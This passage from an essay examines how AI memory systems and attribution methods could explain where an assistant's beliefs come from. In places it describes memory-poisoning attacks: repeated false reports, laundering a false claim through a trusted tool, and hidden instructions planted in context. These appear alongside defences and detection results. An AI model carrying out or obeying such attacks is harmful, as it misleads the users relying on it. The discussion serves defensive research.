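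Summarising causes further losses. If the assistant condensed Ana's rule and several others into "the side doors close in the evening", it would need to keep a pointer to each original message. In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) compare their memory system with ten others. Mastra keeps a dated log of observations and rewrites it when it gets too long, which leaves no trail from a surviving observation to its source. Memobase deletes the raw messages after processing them, so nobody can trace a fact back or correct a misreading. Zhu and Wu are describing their competitors, but readers can check these design choices.

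Merging is also risky. Mem0 compares each new fact with similar stored ones and may overwrite an old one, losing its history. If the handbook's rule overwrites Ana's, the assistant will cite only the handbook. If the system keeps both names without recording that one copied the other, they may be counted as two independent sources. Graphiti loses less history because it marks an outdated link as invalid instead of deleting it.

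Even a complete record may not reach the partner. The search software might copy only the claim into the model's context, in which case the model can only guess at the name and date. If the whole record does reach the context, the model may still leave out the date or credit the wrong person when it writes the answer. It would be safer for ordinary code to print the stored fields next to the answer.

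### Why-provenance and where-provenance

Database researchers worked on a similar problem long before language models had memories. A query can combine rows from several tables, and someone looking at the result may want to know where it came from. In *Why and Where* (2001), Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan showed that this question has two answers. The *why-provenance* of a result is the source rows that together are enough for the query to return it. The *where-provenance* of a value is the place in the source tables the query copied it from.

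Suppose the assistant's database contains these rows:

| Row | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | Rules | North door, locked from 18:00 (entered from Ana's message) |
| r2 | Rules | North door, locked from 18:00 (entered from the handbook) |
| b1 | Bookings | Book club, 19:00, north door |

A query for every event that starts after its door has been locked, along with the locking time, returns "book club, 18:00". The why-provenance of this result is either {b1, r1} or {b1, r2}, since the booking and either rule are enough to produce it. These alternatives resemble the minimal sets of assumptions in de Kleer's truth maintenance system. The where-provenance of "18:00" is the time in r1 and the time in r2. The booking is part of the reason for the result, but the query didn't copy "18:00" from it.

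An organiser who asks why the book club has a problem needs the why-provenance. Someone who thinks "18:00" is a typing error needs the where-provenance, because it identifies the cells to correct. Neither shows that the handbook's author copied Ana, unless somebody has recorded that too.

Database software can compute both kinds because every operation in a query has an exact definition. Where-provenance is more fragile because it depends on how the programmer wrote the query. Two queries can return the same results every time even though one copies "18:00" from a table and the other contains it as a constant. Provenance is harder to compute for a language model. Software can list the rows in the model's context, but the model has no defined copying operation that would show which row a sentence came from.

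### A robot taught by a tutor

Skočaj, Kristan and colleagues (2011), in *A system for interactive learning in dialogue with a tutor*, describe an early learning system, a robot that learned colours and basic shapes in conversation with a human tutor. The robot recorded what it learned about its surroundings as beliefs, which it built from what it saw and what it was told, and used to plan its behaviour. Either the tutor or the robot could start the learning, because the robot had a built-in drive to extend its knowledge.

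The origin of a belief is harder to state for a learner like this than for the building assistant. Suppose a tutor teaches a robot the word "red" with a box and several other objects, and the robot later judges that a new cup is red. The robot saw the cup, but it needed the earlier lessons to classify the colour, so a full account would mention both the observation and the lessons. If the robot adjusts a single visual model after each lesson and keeps no list of lessons, it can report that a tutor taught it "red", but not which example led it to call an orange cup red.

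### Three memory designs from 2026

Several recent memory systems for language-model agents store origins along with beliefs. Three of them show how differently engineers can do this.

| | Agent Zero Memory | Nous | MHG-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored with a belief | Type of origin, creation time, pointer to the raw source | Probabilities before and after each change, time, evidence text | Date, source details and images for each observation |
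| After a correction | Adds a new dated event and keeps the old one | Shifts the probabilities and logs the change | Adds a state to a history linked to its evidence |
| What the evaluation measured | Accuracy of answers | Accuracy of answers, resistance to false reports | Accuracy of answers, quality of memory and retrieval |

In Agent Zero Memory, each item records whether it came from a scan, an inference, a document, a dialogue or a manual entry. It also has a pointer that leads back to the original message or file, through intermediate summaries if necessary. A language model extracts much of the memory from chats and files, but the system separately keeps *source-locked* facts from the user's own curated notes. Ordinary code transfers these facts, so no model can reword or add to them. If Ana's rule were among the notes, a later inference that side doors generally stay open until eight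 could not overwrite it.

Agent Zero also restricts the model's answers with what Zhu and Wu call a citation lock. The model may cite only items that it opened during its search, and each claim in its answer must have support from a cited item. Otherwise the model has to decline to answer. Zhu and Wu conclude that this structurally excludes fabrication, which seems too strong. Software can check that the model opened Ana's message before citing it, but judging whether the message supports the answer requires interpretation, and they describe no comparable check for that. A model could open her message, cite it and still answer that the door is locked after five.

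Nous, which Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes, is built around changes of belief. It assigns a probability to each possible value of an attribute, such as the state of the north door, and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. Each update produces a record called a delta, which contains the probabilities before and after, the time, the text of the evidence, and a measure of surprise:

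surprise = −log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability the system had given to the reported value. Suppose after Ana's message the assistant gives "locked" a probability of 0.8 and "open" 0.2. A visitor then reports walking in at seven, and the assistant considers visitors as reliable as Ana. The surprise is −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.3 bits. The visitor's report cancels out Ana's, so both probabilities become 0.5. With this delta, the assistant could tell a partner that it had been fairly confident until the visitor's report. But a delta has no separate field for who supplied the evidence, so the visitor's name would be recorded only if it appeared in the text.

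*Remembering Through Change* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes MHG-Mem, which is designed to keep evidence intact when a system merges observations, including images. It stores each observation as a separate fact and groups the facts that concern the same object. A language model reads each group in order and writes a history of what changed, and the system links each state in the history to the fact behind it. The result is a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two items. In one example, a user is choosing a wall colour and the candidate changes from sage green to terracotta. The agent follows the links to two facts and opens the original images to check the colours. With this design, the building assistant could summarise two photographs of a door sign as a change of hours and still show the partner both photographs.

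None of these designs, as described, has a field for where a source got its information. If the handbook's author copied Ana's message, Agent Zero would have valid pointers to two documents, Nous would update its probabilities twice, and MHG-Mem would group two facts.

Singh tested the effect of repeated false reports by simulating an attacker who sends a memory up to 50 of them after it has received four true reports from trusted sources. A memory that accepted the majority claim resisted three false reports but always accepted the false claim after ten. Nous resisted all 50 because Singh had capped the reliability of each report at the trust assigned to its channel, which was 0.2 for the attacker's channel. The cap was necessary because wording is a poor guide to reliability when an attacker chooses the words, and Singh's software gave confidently phrased false claims an average reliability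 of 0.96.

The defence discounts untrusted channels but doesn't recognise copies. When there are two possible values, a report with a reliability of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.5, which is 1, so any number of such reports has no effect. At 0.6, each report multiplies the odds by 1.5, and ten of them multiply the odds by more than 50. Singh found that the defence worked up to a rating of 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. It also failed completely when the false claim passed through a trusted tool and took on the tool's higher rating. To prevent this, the system would have to trace the claim back to its untrusted origin, which Singh considers essential but leaves to future work. When true corrections arrived through a channel with a low rating, the cap reduced average accuracy on questions with conflicting evidence from 100 to 54 per cent.

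### What the evaluations measured

The evaluations of these systems mostly tested their answers rather than their accounts of where beliefs came from. Agent Zero scored 95.6 per cent on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about past conversations, and 93.6 per cent on LoCoMo, a similar set of 1,540. A language model marked the answers. Zhu and Wu did not report how often the citations pointed to the right source, or how the system would have performed without its provenance fields. Singh cites an audit that found errors in about 6.4 per cent of LoCoMo's answer key. If that is right, a system that always answered correctly would score about 93.6 per cent under strict marking, so LoCoMo can measure little further improvement.

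Singh's results suggest that information about sources matters mainly when the sources conflict. On part of LoCoMo, Nous did no better with its belief updating than with a simple rule of keeping the newest value. But on 60 artificial scenarios with contradictory or outdated statements, leaving aside a set designed to mislead it, Nous scored 100 per cent, compared with 67 for keeping the newest value and 90 for a language model that read every statement. In these scenarios, Nous estimated reliability from how confidently each speaker phrased the claim, and Singh had written them so that the confident claims were mostly the true ones.

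Tang and colleagues came closest to measuring how much links to evidence help. With one of their models, adding links from each history to its supporting facts raised the average score from 71.7 to 73.3 per cent. When they removed the tool for opening the original dialogue and images, the score fell to 69.8. Access to original sources therefore made the agent's answers somewhat more accurate. The scoring was automatic, however, and none of the three evaluations includes results from people who asked where a belief came from and used the reply.

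### What ChatGPT shows its users

Origin records reached a mass audience in May 2026, when OpenAI added a feature called memory sources to ChatGPT. *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) describes it as showing users what context ChatGPT used to personalise a response. According to the help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the list under a response can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails. Depending on the source, users can open it, mark it as relevant or not, correct or delete a saved memory, or delete the chat.

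The user is the original speaker for most of these sources, so the feature resembles MYCIN's "You said so", and the user can often remember whether what they said is true. But emails and files bring in other people's claims, and a link to an email that repeats Ana's rule won't show whether its sender checked the door.

OpenAI acknowledges that the list may not show every factor that shaped an answer. For example, it said in its launch announcement that ChatGPT might show some of the most relevant past chats instead of all those it had searched and referenced. The help page has a similar warning. A partner can therefore learn from the list that a particular chat probably contributed, but can't conclude that a missing chat played no part.

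The memory itself has also become harder to trace. Thurrott, a technology news site, reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT's older saved memories were a list of separate items, which often went out of date and could contradict one another. That month OpenAI expanded a process it calls dreaming, which combines information from many conversations in the background. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with categories such as work and travel, and reports that ChatGPT's score for keeping information up to date rose from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent in a year. Users can read and correct a summary of this memory, but OpenAI says the summary may omit details, including some from sources that it doesn't display individually.

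Deletion can also separate a belief from its origin. If a user deletes a chat, a saved memory that ChatGPT made from it may remain, even though the user can no longer open the chat. Some plans offer a version history for saved memories, which helps show how an entry has changed.

The software developer Reece (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude also has a dreaming process, while the agents Codex and OpenClaw keep much of their memory in Markdown, a plain-text format. He considers these files fairly transparent, and anyone can open one to see what the agent has stored. But keeping a line such as "north door: locked after 18:00" in a text file rather than a database doesn't make it easier to tell where the agent learned it.

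### A true origin may not be enough

Critics can object that knowing accurately where a belief came from doesn't show whether it is still justified. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, gives an example from his own work. He had told an AI tool to find him only peer-reviewed papers. Much of the most useful work in his field then began to appear as preprints and company white papers, and for months the tool filtered it out. No error appeared, because the only symptom was missing papers. The rule's origin was clear, since he had written it himself.

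This objection is correct, but a belief's origin still has an important use when a system hasn't recorded what the belief depends on. A partner who sees the date 3 March and knows that the hours changed this month can connect the two without the assistant's help, then ask the current caretaker. Illingworth, too, discovered his problem by reading the memory file.

A harder objection is that the record may not have influenced the answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace the behaviour of AI agents, separates what influenced a result from what supports it. It notes that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. Conversely, Ana's message could fully support the answer without having affected it, because the model might have assumed from its training that office doors are locked in the evening. In that case, "Ana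 told me on 3 March" would correctly describe how the belief entered the store, but "I answered this way because Ana told me" would be false.

If ordinary code logs each message it copies into the context, the log is good evidence that the model had the message available. A list that the model writes afterwards is weaker evidence, since the model can get it wrong. VentureBeat, another technology news site, treats ChatGPT's memory sources as the second kind of record. It warned businesses that the list could conflict with their own logs of what a system had retrieved, and advised them to decide in advance which to believe.

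Even a perfect log can only show that the message was available. Agent Zero's citation lock has the same limit, because a model can open an item and cite it without relying on it. To find out whether Ana's message affected the assistant's answer, someone has to remove or edit the message and see whether the answer changes.

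## Accounts as measured causes

On a third view, an account is adequate only if it names what caused the learner's answer. To establish the cause, someone has to change the learner's inputs or training data and see whether the answer changes, rather than ask the learner.

Measuring causes can reveal what the other accounts miss. A chain of recorded reasons leaves out whatever the program failed to record, and a provenance record shows only what the assistant had available. Suppose the assistant's store contains a visitor's email with a hidden instruction to tell everyone that the north door is locked. The assistant might cite Ana's rule, which is in the store and supports the answer. But if deleting the rule changes nothing and deleting the email changes the answer, a technician who trusts the citation will fix the wrong thing. Deleting items can also catch misreadings. If Ana wrote that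 the door is locked "except on event nights" and the assistant tells someone on an event night that it's locked, a search for support in the store would find nothing, but removing items one by one would still lead to her message.

### Leaving out one report at a time

In the simplest version of the test, called leave-one-out, someone removes one item, lets the learner learn again from the rest, and compares the results. Suppose a learner has ten reports about whether the north door is locked at seven in the evening, eight of "locked" and two of "open". It estimates the probability that the door is locked as the share of "locked" reports, 0.80. Removing one "locked" report lowers the estimate to 7/9, or 0.78, while removing one "open" report raises it to 8/9, or 0.89.

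This belief has no single source. If Ana wrote one of the eight "locked" reports, the explanation "because Ana said so" would overstate her influence, since removing her report hardly changes the estimate. The two largest effects come from the reports that contradict the belief, so a list of the most influential reports would mislead a partner unless it also gave the direction of each effect.

If the learner follows the majority and answers only "locked" or "open", removing any one report leaves the answer unchanged, so leave-one-out gives every report a score of zero. The belief still has causes, but they show up only when several reports are removed together. The majority disappears only after six of the eight "locked" reports are removed, and there are 28 ways to choose those six.

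### Estimating the effect without retraining

Nobody can retrain a large language model once for every document it learned from. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought in a shortcut from statistics. They asked how the trained weights would shift if one training example counted for very slightly more, which calculus can answer without retraining, and then scaled the result to the removal of the whole example. The influence of a training example *z* on the model's error for a particular answer *t* is

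influence(*z*, *t*) = −∇L(*t*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here L is the error, which for a language model is usually the −log *p* of its training. The terms are:

- ∇L(*z*), the slope of the error on the training example with respect to every weight. Training on *z* pushes the weights down this slope.
- H, the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average error over all the training data curves as the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks movements that the rest of the data resists and enlarges those it hardly resists.
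- ∇L(*t*), the slope of the error on the answer, which turns a movement of the weights into a change in that error.

Removing one of *n* examples changes its weight by −1/*n*, so the predicted change in the error on *t* is −1/*n* times the influence.

The ten reports are few enough to check this by hand. The learner has one weight, its estimate θ. If its error on a report *x* (1 for locked, 0 for open) is ½(*x* − θ)², the best θ is the average of the reports, 0.80. The Hessian is 1, so removing a report should shift the estimate by about −(*x* − 0.80)/10. That predicts 0.78 without a "locked" report and 0.88 without an "open" one, close to the true 0.78 and 0.89. Adding up the separate predictions for all eight "locked" reports gives 0.64, but the true estimate without them would be 0, because only the two "open" reports would be left. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box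 Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) proposed a correction for groups of examples, which brought the predictions closer to the truth for linear models.

Koh and Liang tested their predictions by retraining on images of handwritten digits. For a simple classifier, the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. But the derivation assumes that the training error has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. In large networks, the error has many low points, the starting point affects which one training reaches, and engineers often stop training early.

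Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts. Two are calculation errors, from treating a curve as a straight line and from solving the equations approximately, and these were small for most networks. The other three arise because influence estimates and retraining measure different things. Influence functions start from the finished network rather than a fresh one. A damping term, which engineers add so that they can invert the matrix, holds the weights near their old values. When training has stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of further training, which the influence estimate leaves out.

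Bae and colleagues found that the estimates closely match the answer to another question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It describes the weights that minimise

(average change in the model's outputs) − (1/*n*) × (error on *z*) + (λ/2) × (squared distance from the old weights)

where λ is the amount of damping. In other words, it pushes the finished model to do worse on one example while changing as little else as possible. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses this response, not retraining, as the standard for judging its estimates of group influence, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the same reformulation for language models.

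The change of question matters to someone asking where a belief came from. "If the model had never read this page, it would have answered differently" is a claim about how the model learned, while the estimate is about what would happen if someone made the finished model unlearn the page. A network trained from scratch without that page might have learned the same fact from another page.

### Texts that influence an answer and texts that state it

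Fact tracing is the search for the training examples behind a model's factual answers. Early tests of it were easy. *TRAK* (2023) used facts that a model had learned in a short extra round of training, and each method had to pick out the right text from a few hundred candidates.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 365 million passages of web text their model had learned from. Their method, TrackStar, computes a compressed gradient for each passage, corrects it for curvature and scales it to a standard length so that long passages don't dominate. It then ranks passages by how closely their gradients align with the gradient for the answer. Their version of TRAK's method scored 0.401 for ranking the right sentence near the top when there were about 300 candidate sentences, but only 0.001 when there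 were 19.6 million.

They gave each method 5,415 facts and examined the ten passages it ranked highest for each. An automatic checker decided whether any of them stated the fact. To measure influence, they gave the finished model one more training step on each passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Search method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
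|---|---|---|
| BM25 (counts shared words, favouring rare ones) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (compares meanings) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

TrackStar was much better than ordinary keyword search at finding text that influences the model, but much worse at finding text that states a fact. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those the dataset labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52 per cent, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90 per cent.

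Some influential passages make sense even though they don't state the fact. When the model had to name the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which is a fair reason to guess Dutch. For the claim that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the claim that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a political scientist in California who shares his first name. Chang and colleagues think the model falls back on such associations, for instance between names and nationalities, when it has little information about the person. But the top passage for the claim that Cadillac was founded in Detroit was a podcast announcement that seems unrelated to Cadillac or Detroit.

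The measurement may partly explain the gap. This test of influence suits TrackStar because TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients, and a training step follows a gradient. The test also starts from the finished model. If the model learned a fact early in training, another statement of that fact will barely change it, even if similar statements taught it the fact. Chang and colleagues suspect that this saturation occurs with very common facts. They also found that the passages TrackStar chose stated the facts more often as models grew larger and trained for longer.

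Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, came closer to a real removal test. They trained one small model on English Wikipedia and a second on the same text minus every sentence they could find that named both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences naming only one half, unless that name was very common. The first model learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the text supported (20.5 per cent), and the second failed on 261 of those 660. The second model therefore still got about three in five right without nearly all the text that could have stated them, perhaps because the test was multiple choice and general associations were enough, or because the filter missed some ways of naming the same thing.

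The 261 lost facts make a good test of influence functions, because the removed sentences demonstrably mattered to them. One of the better methods picked out the ten most influential sentences for each fact. Only 19 per cent of these named both halves of the fact, while 66 per cent named one. This is partly an artefact of scaling every gradient to the same length, which inflates the weight of a name in a very short text. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked high for this reason. The methods did better on some points of grammar. For sentences beginning "there are few" or "there are many", up to 86 per cent of the top ten contained that construction.

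Sindlinger and colleagues used small models and trained each version only once. The single run matters because, as they note, the effect of removing one example can vary a lot between training runs. Even perfect leave-one-out retraining would therefore give a partner an answer that depended partly on chance.

### Matching the words

A cheaper approach ignores the weights and looks for the model's words in its training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built such a tool for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data is public and runs to 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

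1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
2. Keep the stretches least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many words they share with the question and the answer, using BM25.

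The software uses an index for the first step because reading through the training data each time would be far too slow. The index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. The longest match for any phrase is therefore next to the place where the phrase would go in the list, and the software can find that place much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes four or five seconds.

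Liu and colleagues warn that the documents OLMoTrace shows shouldn't be read as causes of the model's answer, or as evidence for it. If a model answers that "the north door is locked after six", OLMoTrace might find those words on a page about a church hall in another country. The model may have learned the phrase there or from one of a thousand other pages, or it may have put the phrase together from common parts. When more than ten documents contain a matching phrase, the tool shows ten at random. Nobody has removed any of these documents from the training data to test whether the answer changes.

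A real source can also fail to match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on very short snippets, but on longer ones each new name broke the match into short fragments that many files share, and the true source no longer ranked first. Matches may also miss the part of an answer that a partner cares about. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced a model's moral judgements and found 86 per cent of the matching text in its reasoning and about 1 per cent in the decision, but a decision is usually only a few words long, so there was much less text to match.

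### What open training data makes checkable

Open data allows a simpler check of whether the model could have read the answer at all. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, did this for nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million public web documents. They took about 14,000 questions from two standard sets and fetched the 100 documents that best matched each question by keyword. They kept the documents that contained the correct answer and had a language model read the surrounding text to remove coincidental matches. For example, "Rihanna" is the expected answer to a question about a Justin Bieber song, but a document that mentions her in connection with Icelandic musicians doesn't answer it. About 66 per cent of the questions in one set and 71 per cent in the other had an answer somewhere in the data.

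The check separated the questions well. One nanochat model, working from memory, gave the expected answer to 19.6 and 11.4 per cent of the supported questions in the two sets, but to only 0.8 and 1.5 per cent of the others. The larger models were more than twice as accurate when the answer was found in more than fifty documents as when it was found in one to five.

With this information, someone can tell a partner that a model's answer appears in sixty documents it trained on, or in none that a search could find. Finding none is a useful warning that the model may be guessing. Finding sixty is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gu and colleagues didn't remove any documents, and questions with widely repeated answers may be easier for other reasons. Like presence in the assistant's store, presence in the training data shows only that the answer was available to the model. The check is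 possible only when a developer publishes its training data, which many don't.

### Removing parts of the context

Ana's message is in the model's context, not its training data, so anyone who runs the model can delete the message and ask again without retraining. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a general method. It divides the context into parts, usually sentences, and deletes a random selection, with each part equally likely to stay or go. It then computes the probability that the model would still give its original answer. After repeating this process a few dozen times, it fits a linear model that predicts the probability based on which parts were kept. Each part's weight in the linear model is its score.

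Suppose the assistant's context holds Ana's message, the notice that opening hours have changed, and a notice that the lift is broken. Five of the trials might look like this:

| Ana's message | Change of hours | Lift notice | Probability of "locked" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | in | in | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| in | in | out | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| in | out | in | 0.88 | 2.0 |
| out | in | in | 0.18 | −1.5 |
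| out | out | out | 0.27 | −1.0 |

The last column is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Cohen-Wang and colleagues predict this instead of the probability because it isn't confined between 0 and 1. One equation fits all five rows:

log-odds = −1.0 + 3.0 × (Ana's message) − 0.5 × (change of hours) + 0 × (lift notice)

Ana's message therefore contributed most to the answer, the change of hours counted slightly against it, and the lift was irrelevant. When there are many parts, the fitting procedure also penalises large weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. This is appropriate because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it reduces the number of trials needed. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

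Deleting parts at random also helps with duplicates. Suppose the store holds Ana's rule and the handbook's copy of it, and either is enough to raise the log-odds from −1 to 2. Deleting only one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Random deletion sometimes removes both, and a linear fit over the four possible combinations gives each a weight of 1.5. The fit predicts log-odds of 2.75 with both present, when the true figure is 2, but it shows the partner that the rule matters.

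Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two small models. With 32 trials, it matched or beat the alternatives, including leave-one-out and a method based on the model's attention weights, at finding the sentences whose removal most reduced the probability of the answer. When they planted malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential part more than 95 per cent of the time, so it would probably have found the visitor's email.

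Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, examined the harder case where the model already knows a fact from training. Deleting the passage that states the fact then makes little difference, so the passage can score near zero. They compared how ContextCite and three similar methods ranked passages before and after further training had put the relevant knowledge into the model's weights. For one model, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical. They also could not use the scores from any of the four methods to identify which passages the model had already learned from.

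Trinh and colleagues count a low score for a supporting passage as a failure, but on the causal view the score may be correct. If the assistant would have assumed from its training that office doors are locked in the evening, Ana's message made no difference, and a score of zero is accurate. However, a partner who sees the zero may conclude that the message is irrelevant, when it is still the best available evidence that the door is locked.

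### Causes that give no reason to believe

Critics of the causal view can object that a list of causes may give the partner no reason to believe the claim. The Amsterdam recording credit may well have helped a model place the Munich Symphony Orchestra in Germany, but it isn't evidence that the orchestra is German. Jessie's brain lesion explains her beliefs without giving her any reason to think them true. For a fact stored in a large model's weights, an accurate list might be hundreds of sentences that mention Paris or France but not both, and it's hard to see how a partner could use it.

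I think the natural reply is that a measured cause at least can't be the learner's rationalisation, because the measurement doesn't rely on the learner's own account. Lehrer's lawyer can recite an excellent argument for his client's innocence, but he would go on believing in that innocence without the argument, and would stop if he lost his faith in the cards. A test that removed each in turn would show this however well he argued.

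The reply covers the measurement, but not the choice of which results to show. The list is long, and whoever chooses from it may be tempted to keep the two passages that make sense and drop the podcast announcement. A language model summarising the list could do the same. The partner would then get a plausible story again, this time made from real measurements.

A list of causes can also give the partner a reason for doubt. For each of a model's answers to 2,000 questions, Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed the model only the sentences that ContextCite had ranked highest and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones substantially better this way than when it checked them against the whole context. The partner can check answers the same way. If the assistant says that the north door is locked, but the most influential item in its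 context was the notice about the lift, the partner should check the door.

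## Accounts as answers to a particular partner

Any account of a belief has to leave something out. A chain of reasons can continue through premise after premise, a provenance record can have nine fields, and a measured list of causes can have hundreds of entries. On a fourth view, the partner's needs should decide what the account includes. An account is adequate when it answers this partner's question and the partner can question it further.

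Suppose three people ask at seven o'clock why the assistant thinks the north door is locked, and it tells each that Ana said so on 3 March. The building manager, who wrote this month's notice about opening hours, sees that the message is older than the notice. A courier with a heavy parcel doesn't know that the hours have changed and still can't tell whether to walk round to the south entrance. A technician tracing a wrong answer already knows what Ana wrote and wants to know whether her message affected the reply. The answer is true, but it helps only the manager, because the three people know different things and have different goals.

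*A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) takes a similar distinction, between the cognitive and social processes of explaining, from Tim Miller's review of explanation in the social sciences. In the cognitive process, the explainer identifies the causes of an event and selects some of them as the explanation. In the social process, the explainer passes on knowledge until the listener has enough information to understand the causes. The three earlier views mostly concern the cognitive process, which a system could carry out perfectly and still fail at the social one.

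People often find out what they want to know only after hearing a first answer, so the assistant can't manage the social part just by keeping a profile of each partner and choosing the right answer in advance. The courier may ask why, learn that the information dates from March, and only then think to ask whether anything has changed since. No profile would have contained that second question, because it arose from the first answer. On this view, the explainer and the listener work out the explanation together, and the listener's questions and signs of confusion are part of the process.

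### The moves in an explanation

Madumal and colleagues wanted to know what such conversations look like in practice. Earlier models of explanation dialogues were largely theoretical, so they collected 398 real ones from journalists' interviews, chatbot transcripts, question-and-answer sessions on the website Reddit and hearings of a supreme court. They labelled each piece of text by what it did, such as asking a why-question or acknowledging an answer, and derived a protocol from the patterns:

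1. The listener asks a question, or the explainer volunteers an explanation.
2. After a question, the explainer either answers or asks for clarification.
3. After an explanation, the listener can acknowledge it, ask a follow-up question or dispute it.
4. A follow-up question leads to further explanation. A dispute opens an argument inside the explanation, in which the explainer can concede, give a counter-argument or explain further.
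5. The dialogue ends after an explanation, an acknowledgement or an argument. A question on a new topic starts another dialogue.

A typical dialogue in the collection contained several questions, explanations and acknowledgements. Arguments were common between people, except on Reddit, but rare with chatbots. In every group except Reddit, a dialogue was most likely to end with an explanation, and the listener often said nothing to show whether it had helped.

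The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed a model with a separate examination stage, in which the explainer tests whether the listener has understood. Madumal and colleagues found no such stage in their data, and in their protocol the listener's acknowledgement takes its place. This is probably realistic, but an acknowledgement such as "I see" is weak evidence of understanding, since people also say it to be polite or to end a conversation.

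In a test of the protocol, 14 people played the board game *Ticket to Ride* on a computer. Players compete to build railway routes between cities, and a software agent predicted the opponent's plans from the opponent's moves and eye movements. The players believed that the agent was writing to them, but a hidden person turned its predictions into chat messages. In one conversation, the agent predicted a route from Pittsburgh to Houston because the opponent kept looking at it. The player replied that the opponent was going to El Paso instead. The agent accepted the correction and added that the opponent was now looking at El Paso.

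Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. The other five broke its order because moves overlapped, for example when a player began to argue before the agent had answered a question. The hidden person playing the agent was following the protocol, so the agent's half of each dialogue was bound to fit, which makes the result less impressive. It still suggests that people who think they are talking to a machine will ask follow-up questions and argue if they get the chance. The test didn't measure whether the dialogues improved the players' understanding of the predictions. The protocol also treats the argument about El Paso as settled regardless of where the opponent was actually going.

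### Which "why" the partner means

In the second step of the protocol, the explainer may need to ask what the question is about. Mota and Sridharan (2021), in *Answer me this*, gave this ability to a simulated version of their table-top robot, which already explained its beliefs by tracing them through its rules. In one example, the robot has moved a red cube and a yellow cube to the table at different times, and a person asks why it put "the cube" there. The right answer depends on which cube the person means, so the robot asks what colour it is. When the person says yellow, the robot explains that it had to put a cylinder on the green cube and that the yellow cube was in the way.

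The robot chooses its clarifying question with three tests, which it applies in order until one candidate remains:

1. It prefers attributes that leave the fewest possible objects. The two cubes have similar shapes and sizes, so only colour separates them.
2. It prefers questions that mention fewer attributes, because long questions are more likely to confuse people.
3. It ranks the remaining attributes with a weighted sum of two scores, one for how much people like to use the attribute when they describe objects and one for how well the robot can detect it.

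With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, colour might score 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66, compared with 0.50 for size and 0.36 for shape, so the robot would ask about colour first.

The robot can also use its rules to narrow down the possibilities before asking. If someone tells it to put a mug on "the yellow object" and there are three, it can rule out the rubber duck because its surface is uneven and the yellow cylinder because something is already on top of it. The robot then asks whether the person means the yellow block. Mota and Sridharan tested the method on 200 simulated scenes with between two and ten possible objects. Their method needed one question, while one that chose attributes at random needed at least two on average. The robot's answers after that one question were also more accurate, especially when it used its rules.

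The building assistant could apply the same idea to beliefs. If it says that the north door is locked and that visitors should use the south entrance, "Why do you think that?" could refer to either claim. It could also refer to an earlier time, if the assistant gave a different answer last week. A short question would settle both points. But Mota and Sridharan's method resolves only which object and which moment the person means, not whether "why" asks for an origin, a supporting reason or a cause. Most people would find it strange to be asked which of those they meant, so the assistant would probably do better to give a brief answer and use the partner's next question to find out what was missing.

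### Starting from what the listener accepts

Even after the assistant has identified the question, a correct answer can fail because it rests on something the partner has no reason to accept. Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, model this with justification logic, a branch of logic whose formulas include the reasons for beliefs as well as the beliefs. They write

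⟦*t*⟧ᵢ *F*

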